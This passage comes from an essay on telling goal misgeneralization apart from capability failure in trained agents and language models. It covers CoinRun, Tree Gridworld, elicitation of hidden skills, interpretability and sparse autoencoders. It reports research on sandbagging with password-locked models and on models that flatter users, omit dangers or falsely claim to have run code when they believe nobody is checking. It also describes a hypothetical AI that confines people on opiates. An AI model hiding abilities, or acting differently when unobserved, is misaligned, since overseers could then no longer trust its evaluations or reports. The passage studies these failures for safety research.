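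Shah and colleagues tested the agent in simulated worlds 32 metres square, with obstacles and five spheres. They kept the partner present throughout and ran each pairing with 100 random seeds. With an expert partner, the agent did about as well as the expert. With an "anti-expert", which always went to a wrong sphere next, the agent still found its way round obstacles but kept following its partner to wrong spheres. It scored well below zero, far worse than a random policy.

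The agent always received its past reward as part of its input. The designers would have liked it to follow the partner into the first wrong sphere, notice the negative reward and start exploring for itself. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) explains that they had not set out to produce the failure, which arose in the earlier work on cultural transmission.

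The test gives a clear result for the same agent's capability failure, in which it got stuck because Shah and colleagues had flipped its view. The flipped scene doesn't move as the agent's training would lead it to expect, so an agent that could relearn how its movements change the picture would find the mistake without observing any reward.

In both runs, the agent's input contained information that could have exposed the mistake, but the agent did not use it. Unused information is therefore not a mark of goal failure. The agent was no longer training during these tests, so it could use its input only in ways it had already learned. It had learned to store an order of spheres for later, but it had probably had little reason to learn to check its partner, which was always right during training.

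The test is harder to apply to the run with the anti-expert because the designers wanted the agent to visit the spheres in the right order, which it had to find out in each episode. Perhaps the agent was trying to do that but relied on a bad source. That would be a mistake in Q, and the negative readings were evidence against that source. Or perhaps its goal was simply to follow its partner. The readings would then contradict nothing, since the agent could predict every penalty correctly and still follow. To tell which, we would need to know what the agent does when it expects a penalty, but the experiment recorded its path and score, not its expectations. "Goal failure" is the natural label for the behaviour, but the agent may instead have lacked the skill of learning from a bad result.

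The agent's creators suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn whom to follow. This might well work, but it would work under either description, so its success would not show which is right.

Agents can also fail to use information available during training, as another of Shah and colleagues' experiments shows. In Monster Gridworld, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. Picking up a shield earns nothing. The researchers trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested them on episodes of 200 steps. In the longer episodes, the agents often destroyed all the monsters but went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had encountered grids without monsters, and they switched to apples. The rewards in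 the short episodes already distinguished apples from shields, and the agents could see the whole grid, so they could see when no monsters were left.

The reward function was never ambiguous about shields, so the features that split were "shield" and "shield that will be of use", much as with the spare keys in Keys and Chests. Neither experiment tested whether an agent that correctly predicted that the extra object was useless would still go out of its way to get it. An agent that did so would value the object itself.

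### An agent that cuts down its forest

In Tree Gridworld, the agent keeps learning and there is no separate test. It moves around a ten-by-ten grid that starts with ten trees, and earns a point for each tree it chops down. New trees grow more readily when more are standing. With n trees left, the probability that another appears is

r = max(10⁻⁶, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11)

If the game makes this draw once per step, the formula gives the following waiting times.

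| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 steps |
| 6 | 0.243 | 4.1 steps |
| 3 | 0.173 | 5.8 steps |
| 1 | 0.087 | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |

An agent can cut down many of the trees with little harm, but cutting down the last one is disastrous. Shah and colleagues ran 256 copies of the grid at once and never reset them. At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so most grids had about ten trees. As it got better at chopping, its reward rose and the number of trees fell. It kept chopping even when only one to three trees were left, until most grids were bare and it got almost no reward for a long time. Then the agent learned to leave the last few trees alone, and the forest recovered. By the end it hardly chopped when there were six or fewer trees, chopped readily when there were seven or more,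 and usually kept between six and nine standing.

Shah and colleagues treat all of the agent's experience up to a given moment as its training data. Until reward first peaked, getting better at chopping always increased it, so the data fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". They call what came next goal misgeneralization.

The asymmetry suggests a different label, capability failure. The reward is one point per tree under both descriptions, and they differ in how chopping affects later growth, which is a matter of prediction. An agent that wanted as many points as possible over a long period would have spared the last trees if it had foreseen the bare grid, so by the test its failure would be one of capability. An agent that cared only about the next few points would have cleared the grid even with perfect foresight, and its failure would be one of goals. The trained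 agent's later restraint does not show which kind it was, because the bare period supplied both new observations and very low rewards, and the training method used both.

The agent with the anti-expert had the relevant information in its input and ignored it. The tree-chopping agent had little such information, since it had seen few nearly bare grids and could find out what happens on a bare grid only by making one. Even then, evidence about recovery was scarce, because if all 256 grids were bare, a new tree would appear in one of them about every 3,900 steps. When the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, neither the trees nor the agent's reward ever recovered.

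A mistake can therefore be unsafe even when observation can correct it. Ngo and colleagues use the experiment to make this point about systems that keep training after release. They think a key question is whether the training corrects unwanted behaviour before that behaviour does unacceptable harm. They add that continued training doesn't end distribution shift, because the world keeps changing and a changing policy also creates new situations.

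### Where predictions and goals are hard to separate

The test depends on what a system would do with better predictions, so it assumes that the system makes predictions. The CoinRun agents are *model-free*, which means that nobody built a transition model into them. Ngo and colleagues say that how far such policies implicitly plan towards goals is an important open question. They cite evidence that the ingredients of such planning can develop, including model-free agents in a simple car-racing game that learned to predict the outcomes of their actions as a by-product.

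Many model-free methods also train a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a given state. This estimate combines what is rewarded with what is likely to be present, and the test needs to keep those apart. A high value beside the end wall might mean that the wall itself is treated as rewarding, or that a coin is likely to be there. Observation without reward readings could correct only the expectation about the coin.

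Goals also refer to things the system has to recognise. In a maze like those of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, an agent that relies on the green colour channel misses a pure red line. If it kept learning, it could discover from the red channel that something was there, but not whether the designers would count a red line as the goal. A single failure to reach the line may therefore combine a mistake that further observation can correct with one that it can't.

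Some systems are designed so that their goals depend on the features they use for prediction. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge points out that the reward model used to train a language model is often a small network, or a single linear layer, on top of a large general-purpose model. With a linear layer, the score is w · φ(s), a weighted sum of the features φ(s) that the large model computes. If better prediction changes φ, the score changes too, even though the weights w stay the same. Learning about the world could then repair the goal or damage it.

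Millidge takes the small size of reward models as evidence that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so he expects good judgement to generalize further than capabilities. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares takes the opposite view that capabilities generalize better, and calls this one of the most central technical challenges. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* agrees with Soares, arguing that training's bias towards simplicity helps "acting smart" generalize more than it helps acting in line with human values. The asymmetry gives their side some support, because the world can keep correcting a system's predictions after its designers stop giving it rewards. But Millidge's argument is about how often a system makes mistakes in the first place. If judging is as easy as he thinks, many goals may generalize correctly without needing correction.

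Whether a prediction is good enough depends on a standard of accuracy, and Armstrong leaves the choice of standard open. If we grade a model of CoinRun by the share of pixels it predicts correctly, a model that always leaves coins out could still get a very high grade, because a coin takes up few pixels. We could give coins extra weight, but only if we already thought they mattered, and then our view of the goal would affect our verdict on the predictions. Perfect predictions would satisfy every standard, but no real system makes them. Two observers could therefore agree about everything a system has seen and still disagree about whether its predictions were at fault.

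### When people have no answer either

The test also assumes that the designers wanted something definite in the new situation. They may not have in Armstrong's example of a being without continuous experience. If people's concept of happiness doesn't determine whether such a being is happy, then no way of extending "happy" to it is the intended one, and an AI that acts on one of these extensions has not missed its designers' goal. If the AI has also made no false prediction, its behavior is neither a capability failure nor a goal failure.

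People asked to label such cases would have to make up their minds as they went, and the order of the cases might influence their decisions. A later decision could make the AI's earlier behaviour count as a goal failure, even though the AI itself would not have changed.

Armstrong compares the problem to ordinary moral reasoning. People start with firm intuitions about familiar cases, find that the features behind them can occur separately, and then have to work out what to do with the intuitions. He doubts that any well-defined system of morality exists for an AI to approximate, and would rather have it handle each split as it arises and act cautiously in the meantime. Some questions may never need an answer, such as how to treat a race of willing slaves if nobody ever creates one.

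### A wrong concept or a bundle of drives

A wrong goal can be a mixture of drives rather than a single concept that the system extends badly. In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Soares imagines two AIs that tell people jokes and buy them flowers during training. The first cares about making people happy, but its concept of happiness matches the human one only in ordinary cases. Once it is powerful enough, it puts each person in a heavily defended cell and pumps them full of opiates. The second never aimed at happiness, but had a mixture of other drives, such as desires for energy and memory, that happened to balance out as kindness. More power upsets that balance, and the AI spends most of its resources on satisfying those other drives.

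Soares thinks the two AIs need different solutions. Designers would have to make the first AI's concept of happiness match theirs even in extreme cases. They would have to get the second AI to care about one particular concept at all.

Soares worries that people who fail to distinguish the two will dismiss both as a "skill issue", arguing that a smarter AI would know what people mean by "happy". He agrees that it probably would, and notes that GPT-4 could already explain what is wrong with the opiates. But knowing what people mean is part of Q, since it helps a system predict what they will say and do, and R can stay the same however much Q improves. The "skill issue" reply would be right about an AI whose goal was to bring about whatever people mean by happiness. A mistaken idea of happiness would then be a false prediction, which the AI could correct by studying people, given suitable assumptions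 about how their behaviour relates to what they mean. A better understanding of happiness would not change what the second of Soares's AIs pursues.

A commenter under the post thought the first case was just a particular case of the second, because what counts as "one clean goal" depends on the ontology, the basic kinds of thing that a description recognises. The formalism partly supports this. Armstrong's odd mixture of cube, smooth, dark and red is a bundle of weights, but it fits the old cases as well as "count red" does, and it would look like a single concept to anyone who had a short word for it. The two cases still differ in practice. A designer could try to correct the first AI's idea of happiness with examples of miserable people on opiates, but the second AI's aims include no idea of happiness to correct.

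Soares also dislikes the word "misgeneralization", especially for the second case, because it suggests that the system had the right concept and extended it badly. In his analogy with evolution, primates that invented condoms were not misapplying a concept of genetic fitness, since they had never been trying to maximise their fitness. One reader defended the word as a neutral description of what a system does outside the situations where it was rewarded. On this view, "mis" refers to the programmer's plan, as when she says that her software did the wrong thing. Another replied that the word still hints at some naturally correct generalization. He suggested "malgeneralization", but worried that people might read it as short for "malevolent generalization".

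Another commenter was evidently a co-author of the paper by Langosco and colleagues, since he called its definition "our definition". He would not apply the term to the first AI. If its designers had rewarded it for making people happy, he wrote, it would still be doing fine by that reward, so the fault would lie in the reward. He also thought the definition was flawed, partly because it is "generally sketchy to extend the reward function beyond the training distribution". The definition requires a low reward in the new situation, so it needs a reward function that covers that situation. The rule about the coin does, because a coin in the middle of a level is still clearly a coin. A rule about making people happy covers the cells only if we can say whether the people in them are happy, and another commenter said his view of Soares's distinction depended on the answer.

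## Whether retraining or looking inside the network settles it

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can only watch behaviour, but researchers with a trained network can also train it further and measure how quickly it changes, or alter the signals inside it. Two systems that behave identically may respond differently to these interventions, so the interventions can provide evidence that no record of behaviour contains. With that evidence, whether a failure is classed as one of capability or of goals could depend less on who is classifying it.

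### Capabilities as tasks that are quick to tune

Shah and colleagues build retraining into their definition of a capability. A system is capable of a task in some setting if someone can tune it to do the task well there, and do so quickly compared with learning the task from scratch. The tuning could be a better-worded prompt or training on a small amount of data. They call the definition provisional and hope that others will improve on it.

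They therefore define a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the system already performs the corresponding task well without tuning. Its goals in a setting are the capabilities it shows there without tuning. By this definition, the CoinRun agent has at least two goals in the training levels, getting the coin and reaching the end, but only the second in the test levels.

To classify a failure in a new situation, an observer would go through four steps:

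1. State the intended task and confirm that the untuned system does it badly.
2. Tune the system on that task in the new situation, and record how much tuning it needs before it does well.
3. Train a fresh system on the same task. If the original needed much less training, it was capable of the task. Otherwise this is a capability failure.
4. If the original was capable, look for another task that it performs well untuned. If there is one, this is a goal failure.

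The test avoids the collapse of the distinction that Koch and Langosco described, in which no system can be incompetent. If a robot that falls over on ice takes as long to learn to walk on ice as a new robot would, it has a capability failure, whatever goal we invent for it.

Some failures get through the third step and then fit neither label. Shah and colleagues' example of a capability failure is an agent that got stuck when they turned its view upside down. They chose that label from the agent's behaviour and did not report retraining it. If a little tuning would have got it moving again, it was capable of the task by their definition, but getting stuck near the top of the map does not look like success at any other task.

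Shah and colleagues' flight-booking assistant has three weights, for cost, stops and night flights. They call what quick tuning means for such a system "a thorny question", and settle it by allowing anyone to change the weights directly. With weights of 1, 0 and 0 the assistant picks the most expensive flight, so it is capable of that task. It is not capable of picking the journey with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for daytime flights. An observer who also allowed a programmer to add one feature would say the assistant was capable of this task too.

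### What the observer still chooses

No published CoinRun result gives the figures this test needs. The 2% result does not, because those agents saw randomly placed coins from the start of training. The numbers in the following example are therefore invented. An agent that runs past coins gets further training on levels with randomly placed coins. An observer calls it capable if it then gets the coin in at least 90% of new levels.

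| Levels used for tuning | Trained agent gets the coin | Fresh network gets the coin | Verdict at this budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 4% | Capability failure |
| 1,000 | 78% | 9% | Capability failure |
| 10,000 | 93% | 35% | Goal failure |
| 100,000 | 97% | 92% | None, because a fresh network learns the task too |

Two observers can study the same agent and the same training runs and still disagree, because one who thinks 1,000 levels of retraining is a generous allowance will conclude that the agent could not fetch a coin from the middle of a level, while one who allows 10,000 will conclude that it could and was heading somewhere else.

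Comparing the trained agent with a fresh network removes some of this freedom. Among these budgets, the trained agent first passes 90% with a tenth of the levels that the fresh network needs. Someone must still decide whether ten times faster counts as quick, but not whether 10,000 levels is a lot.

But the ratio is a poor measure of whether the agent could recognise a coin. A fresh network has to learn to jump gaps and dodge monsters before it can reach many coins, and the trained agent can already do both, so it would have a large head start even if it had to learn from nothing what a coin looks like away from a wall. A better comparison would be an agent that had learned to run right in levels without coins. If the original agent learned to fetch coins much faster than that one, it had probably learned something about coins before the tuning. If they learned equally fast, both probably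 learned about coins during the tuning. This comparison departs from Shah and colleagues' definition, which specifies learning from scratch.

How quickly the agent learns during retraining can also depend on how the task is described. "Get the coin" could include coins that the agent has already passed, and to get those it would have to turn round and go left, which it had little reason to do in training. If the tuning levels contain many such coins, the agent may learn slowly even though it recognises every coin on the screen. The same agent might learn "stop for coins on the way" almost at once.

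### Models with a password

Researchers have measured, mostly in language models, how much tuning it takes to bring out a hidden skill, a process they call elicitation. Developers care about elicitation because a model that can do something dangerous may not do it when simply asked.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid skills in language models, so they knew which skills were there to find. They trained the models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For programming, the locked model had about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and imitated a model with about 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden skills without the password.

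On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one correct demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full written answer gives the model more information than a single letter does, and is harder to memorise. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, even when each area had its own password.

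The weak model is a control. Without the password, the locked model programmed about as badly as the weak one. But the weak model had already trained on the strong model's answers and was still weak. Tuning can therefore reveal a difference between two systems whose ordinary answers are about equally bad.

The result depended on the method of tuning. When the researchers had no demonstrations, they had the model try problems and rewarded its correct answers. This recovered most of the programming skill but much less of the mathematical skill, because the model was imitating a weaker one that was very bad at mathematics and so produced few correct answers to reward. An observer who had only this method might have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the skill. Demonstrations from a mediocre model, which were often wrong, also left performance below the level the password unlocked, however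 many the researchers used.

How the skill came to be hidden also mattered. In a toy task, small networks applied a series of simple functions to four digits. Networks that were locked throughout training took two to four times as much data to unlock as networks that learned the task first and were locked afterwards. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that skills no one hid on purpose may be harder to unlock than the ones they hid.

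They also use a narrower definition of capability than Shah and colleagues. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers to representative inputs, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt makes it do so. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the skill, so it can tell a model to imitate a professional translator, for example, but can't include a French–English dictionary. Abilities that only further training can bring out do not count. Shah and colleagues would count them if the training was quick, so a model can have a capability under their definition and lack it under the narrower one.

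Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a similar test on locked models with 70 billion parameters. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during an evaluation. Tuning on one correct demonstration restored full performance in every locked model, but it sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging. An improvement after tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model was sandbagging.

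### Eliciting a skill or teaching it

If tuning can teach a skill as well as bring one out, one way to tell which it did is to restrict how much of the network it may change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a model before tuning and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. So few parameters, in a model with billions, are unlikely to hold the whole skill. But recovery follows a smooth logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grows, with no point that marks where elicitation stops and teaching begins.

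Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure instead how much information the model takes in. Imagine sending someone the correct answers to n training examples in order, using the model's own predictions as the code. An answer that the model expects takes few bits and a surprising one takes many. After each answer, the model updates. Once training is over, the average cost of a new example is the test loss, L_test(θ*), where θ* stands for the final parameters. The excess description length is

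EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the model's loss on the answer yᵢ to the input xᵢ, just before the model learns from that example. The EDL is thus the total extra loss on the answers while the model was still learning.

For example, suppose two models each train on 100 examples and both end with a loss of 0.2 bits per example. The first model's loss is 5 bits on each of the first two examples and 0.2 on each of the rest, for a total of 29.6 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.2 gives an EDL of 9.6 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily from 5 bits to 0.2, averaging 2.6 bits per example, so its EDL is 260 − 20 = 240 bits. These results suggest that the first model already had the ability and needed little training to use it, while the second had to learn it.

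A low EDL isn't enough to show that a skill was already present. Training on random labels also gives an EDL near zero, since there is nothing general to learn from them. Donoway and colleagues also point out that learning the expected answer format briefly adds to EDL early in training. *Bits That Count* (2026) finds that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level of performance, and reports controlled experiments that tie this difference to what the model had already learned.

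EDL is much better than an unexplained "quickly". Two researchers who use the same model, data and training method will compute the same number, apart from some variation with the order of the examples. But EDL is defined partly by the training method, so a different method can give a different number for the same model and data.

In some cases the difference may be one of degree. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tested how fast a language model learned the identifier codes for terms in a medical vocabulary. By the tenth pass through the data, the model had stopped improving on terms it already had some latent knowledge of, but it was still learning the others at the twentieth. Within the first group, it learned terms sooner when it had more latent knowledge of them. The paper treats learning a fact as a rate rather than a yes-or-no outcome.

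### One example and a million attempts

A training budget can also be small by one measure and large by another. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single mathematics problem. Its score on MATH500, a standard set of problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, as much as it rose with training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one.

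The problem concerned the pressure of wind on a sail, and the untrained model could already do nearly all of it. It usually reached the last step, the cube root of 2,048, and then gave varying answers. In 57.8% of 128 attempts it answered 12.7 or 12.70, a more accurate value than the official answer of 12.8. It therefore seems unlikely that this one problem taught the model much mathematics.

The model trained on only one example, but it attempted that problem 1,024 times at each training step. Its average score across six tests was still rising between step 100 and step 1,540, by which point it had made nearly 1.6 million attempts. Observers could therefore disagree about whether this was quick tuning, depending on whether they set the limit at one example or at an hour of computing.

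Wang and colleagues also found that for some training problems the improvement may come mainly from correcting the format of the model's answers. A model that puts the right answer in the wrong form already has the skill if the task is to solve the problem, but not if the task is to satisfy the marking program, in which case the model learned something from the tuning.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level word problems that a model of the same size got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Before the training, the model solved 23.5% of them in one random attempt, but with 64 attempts at each, it solved all 29 at least once. So the training did not make the model able to solve any of these problems for the first time.

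Whether the model could already do the problems depends on whether "do" means solving them reliably or at least once in many attempts. A model that solves a problem one time in twenty has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent attempts, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.96. That is enough if someone can check the answers and keep the right one, but a pupil with the same success rate would fail an exam. The paper also reports that much longer training raised accuracy under lenient marking from 30.0% to 40.8%, which it counts as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. The same method can therefore elicit existing ability at first and teach new ability later.

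### Tuning to find a tendency

These studies are about skills, but a goal failure also involves a tendency, since the agent could do what its designers wanted and does something else. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to look for tendencies. For example, any language model can flatter a user, but only some do so when the context suggests nobody is checking.

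They train a model on blatant examples of the behaviour, usually for 100 steps, while updating only a random fraction p of its trainable parameters. Another language model then grades how strongly the behaviour appears in its answers. Since some behaviours are harder to learn than others, they divide this grade by the one the model earns when all its trainable parameters can change:

R = e(M, p) / e(M, 1)

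Here e is model M's score after tuning. If M already has the tendency, R should be high even when p is small.

To test this, they built five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved, for instance by leaving out an obvious danger, when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. The other, the control, never did. Ten ways of prompting the models to misbehave did not distinguish the two models in a pair, but tuning did. For most of the behaviours, the gap between the two models after tuning was widest when 3% to 10% of the parameters could change. With too few, neither model learned anything, and with too many, the control learned to misbehave about as much as the other model.

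These measured results show the same pattern as the invented CoinRun table. The verdict is clear at intermediate budgets but disappears at the smallest and largest ones. An observer has to find the useful range, usually by trying several budgets on a control.

The method also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. After tuning with 5% of the trainable parameters, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

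The share of a model's parameters that appears necessary to recover a behaviour depends on the choice of control. Google's Gemma3-27b-it tends to express what looks like distress after several rounds of conversation. Kane and colleagues reported that Gemma needed 15% to 25% of its parameters to recover its full distress when they compared it with two other models, but only 5% when they compared distress with two unrelated behaviours in Gemma itself, answering in Greek and mentioning birds in nearly every sentence. Both comparisons picked out distress, but they give no single figure for how superficial it is.

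Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. The method also requires examples of the behaviour in advance, so observers can find only tendencies they already know how to describe. For CoinRun, someone would have to think of "run to the right-hand end" before testing for it.

### Two goals in one agent

Tuning trains the network without examining its internals. Someone who examines them might hope to find the goal itself, represented in the network's own terms rather than an observer's. Langosco and colleagues examined the internals of their CoinRun agent and found two candidates for the goal.

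The agent has an *actor*, which picks the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the actor learns to pick moves that lead to higher estimates. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers also computed how much each part of the image affected the estimate, and the end wall affected it at least as much as the coin did.

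The actor does not pursue what the critic values. In the test with the permeable end wall, the agent passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept going right as the estimate fell. Neither the actor nor the critic had learned to value the coin. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic to value the wall.

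The experiment rules out "get the coin" as a description of either the actor or the critic, but an observer who asks for *the* goal of this agent still has to choose between them. The actor is more useful for predicting what the finished agent will do, because it alone picks the moves. But the critic's estimates would help shape the actor in any further training, so predicting the effect of that training requires considering both.

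### Steering a mouse by its own signals

Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They also tried placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training. The larger the region, the better the mouse was at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

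In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the inside of such a network. They identified eleven channels that tracked where the cheese was. Each channel is a grid of internal signals laid out roughly like the maze. By changing the signals in these channels but not the maze, they could partly redirect the mouse to places they chose. They concluded that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context.

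Behaviour alone cannot show whether a mouse that passes the cheese on its way to the corner failed to notice it or noticed it and kept going. If a channel marks the cheese's position while the mouse is passing it, the first explanation seems unlikely. The editing experiment also shows that these signals influence where the mouse goes, which a correlation between the signals and the cheese would not establish.

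A similar experiment on CoinRun could help distinguish an agent that sees the coin but is indifferent to it from one that can't tell the coin from the scenery. Finding a clear internal signal for a coin in the middle of a level would be strong evidence that the agent can distinguish the coin. Failing to find one would be weaker evidence that it can't, because the researchers might have looked in the wrong place.

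Researchers still have to name the signal. In a maze where the only yellow thing is cheese, a channel that responds to cheese looks the same as one that responds to yellow. The yellow line was ambiguous in the same way during the training of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents. Adding more objects to the maze would separate the two descriptions, but someone first has to think of yellow as an alternative.

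### Dictionaries of features

Researchers would not have to supply the names if the network's activity broke down into natural units of its own. The most popular tool for finding such units in language models is the *sparse autoencoder*, an extra network trained on the activity of the first. It takes the list of numbers x that the model produces at some layer and turns it into a longer list, f(x), in which most entries are zero. It then tries to rebuild x from that list:

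f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the vectors b to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x)). The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries of f(x) at once. The function σ keeps all the entries non-negative and most of them at zero. Each entry stands for one feature, and the whole set is called a dictionary, whose size researchers choose.

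People who work with these dictionaries also speak of "feature splitting", which differs from Armstrong's splintering. The model and its surroundings stay the same, but when a researcher trains a larger dictionary on the same activity, one feature of the smaller dictionary turns into several. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite a feature that responded to base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, it became three features, for letters, digits and encoded text.

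Leask and colleagues asked whether a dictionary could be *canonical*, meaning that its features are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Such a dictionary would be a privileged vocabulary. They compared eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for the language model GPT-2 Small, and two for another model, Gemma 2 2B.

Their first method was to move features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed, and if it got worse, the feature repeated what was already there. They found many features that improved the reconstruction, so small dictionaries are incomplete. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 features had 657 with no close match in the one with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure".

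Their second method was to train another sparse autoencoder on the features of a large dictionary, to see whether these broke down into simpler ones. Many did, including a feature for Albert Einstein, which broke down into features for science, famous people and Germany, among others. Given such a breakdown, a language model picked the matching feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the breakdown accounted for only about 55% of the variation among the features.

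Leask and colleagues explain the recombination with an example of colours and shapes. A dictionary with six features can have one for each of three colours and three shapes, so a blue square activates two features. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The penalty on active features favours the larger dictionary, even though it contains no new information. A larger dictionary is therefore not always a finer version of a smaller one.

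This makes it harder to settle the case of the yellow line by looking at the network's own features. One dictionary trained on such an agent might contain "yellow" and "line" as separate features, while a larger one might contain "yellow line" as a single feature. With the first dictionary, it would be natural to ask whether the agent wanted the colour or the shape, but with the second the question would hardly come up.

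The findings cover only two language models and exclude the largest dictionaries. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical features exist. They call the choice of dictionary size subjective and advise researchers to try several sizes and keep whichever suits the task. The method is still disputed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether these dictionaries do better than random baselines, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) examines them for redundant features and for features with several hidden meanings.

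The choice of dictionary is more constrained than a choice of words, though. Every dictionary has to reconstruct the same activity, and researchers can test a feature by changing it and watching what the model does. But even a canonical dictionary, if someone found one, would not separate skills from goals. A feature for "coin ahead" could help an agent choose its target or time its jump, and researchers would have to trace how the agent uses the feature to tell which.

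### Back to the rulers

Together, the two kinds of intervention make some progress on a case that behaviour alone left undecided, the classifier that treats a ruler as a sign of cancer. Shah and colleagues list its capability as "image feature detection", the same capability they list for a system that identifies wolves by the surrounding snow. That description is too broad to distinguish a classifier that can recognise tumours from one that can't.

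A more specific test would be to retrain the classifier on photographs without rulers, and do the same with a similar network never trained on skin lesions. If the classifier needed 50 photographs and the other network needed 5,000, the classifier had very likely already learned something useful about lesions but relied more on the ruler. If both needed 5,000, the test would show no sign of such learning, and "bad at tumours" would be the better description. Researchers could also look for the internal signal that responds to rulers and suppress it. If the diagnoses then became accurate, what the classifier had learned about lesions was already connected to its output.

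These results would show how much faster the classifier learns than a stated control and which internal signals change its answers, regardless of whether anyone preferred to speak of goals or of skills. The observer would still have to choose the control, the training method and how many photographs count as few. If the classifier needed 1,500 photographs, two careful observers could accept every measurement and still disagree about whether to call the failure one of capability or of goals.

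## Detecting that a goal has become ambiguous

Feature splitting suggests a detector that would look for several goals that fit the training data equally well but conflict in the new situation. It can raise an alarm before the system has done anything wrong. It also doesn't require an observer to know the intended goal, attribute a different one to the system and rule out a lack of skill, all of which are needed to establish that a system has a wrong goal. For example, nobody has to settle whether a classifier that relies on rulers has a wrong goal or is bad at recognising malignant tumours, because in either case "has a ruler beside it" and "is malignant" can give different labels to a tumour without a ruler.

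The procedure has three steps:

1. Fit several reward functions, or several classification rules, to the same training data.
2. Apply all of them to new situations and find the ones where they disagree.
3. In those situations, ask a person which is right, act cautiously until someone answers, or act in a way that scores well under all of them.

The first step, detecting the ambiguity, is hard because ordinary training produces one rule, and retraining from another random starting point often produces much the same one, as it did in CoinRun.

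### Training rules to disagree

Two methods address this by training several classifiers together. Both require every classifier to fit the labelled training data, and use unlabelled examples from the new setting to push the classifiers' answers apart. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) penalises any statistical dependence between the answers on these new examples, while *Agree to Disagree* (2022) rewards the classifiers for disagreeing as much as possible.

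Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) point out in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* that each method implicitly assumes a particular *mix rate*, their term for how often the rival concepts disagree in the new data. Penalising dependence works best when the concepts vary independently, which typically means a mix rate of 0.5, while rewarding maximal disagreement works best at a mix rate of 1, where the concepts never agree.

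Suppose a new warehouse holds 90 ordinary rubes and bleggs and 10 objects that are either red eggs or blue cubes. "Count red" and "count cubes" disagree only about those 10. A method that rewards disagreement everywhere also pushes the two rules to disagree about the other 90, so at least one of them has to make contrived exceptions for ordinary rubes or bleggs. Armstrong's requirement that extensions be natural was meant to exclude such rules.

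ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, pushes rules apart more selectively. (Concept extrapolation is Armstrong's name for extending a learned concept safely to new situations.) The user states a lower bound on the mix rate, say 10%. The algorithm then finds the unlabelled examples on which its two classifiers already disagree most, trains them to disagree about those more confidently, and repeats the search. The part of the loss that does this is

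L = (1/k) Σᵢ [ℓ(0 | xᵢ, θ₁) + ℓ(1 | xᵢ, θ₂)] + (1/k) Σⱼ [ℓ(1 | xⱼ, θ₁) + ℓ(0 | xⱼ, θ₂)]

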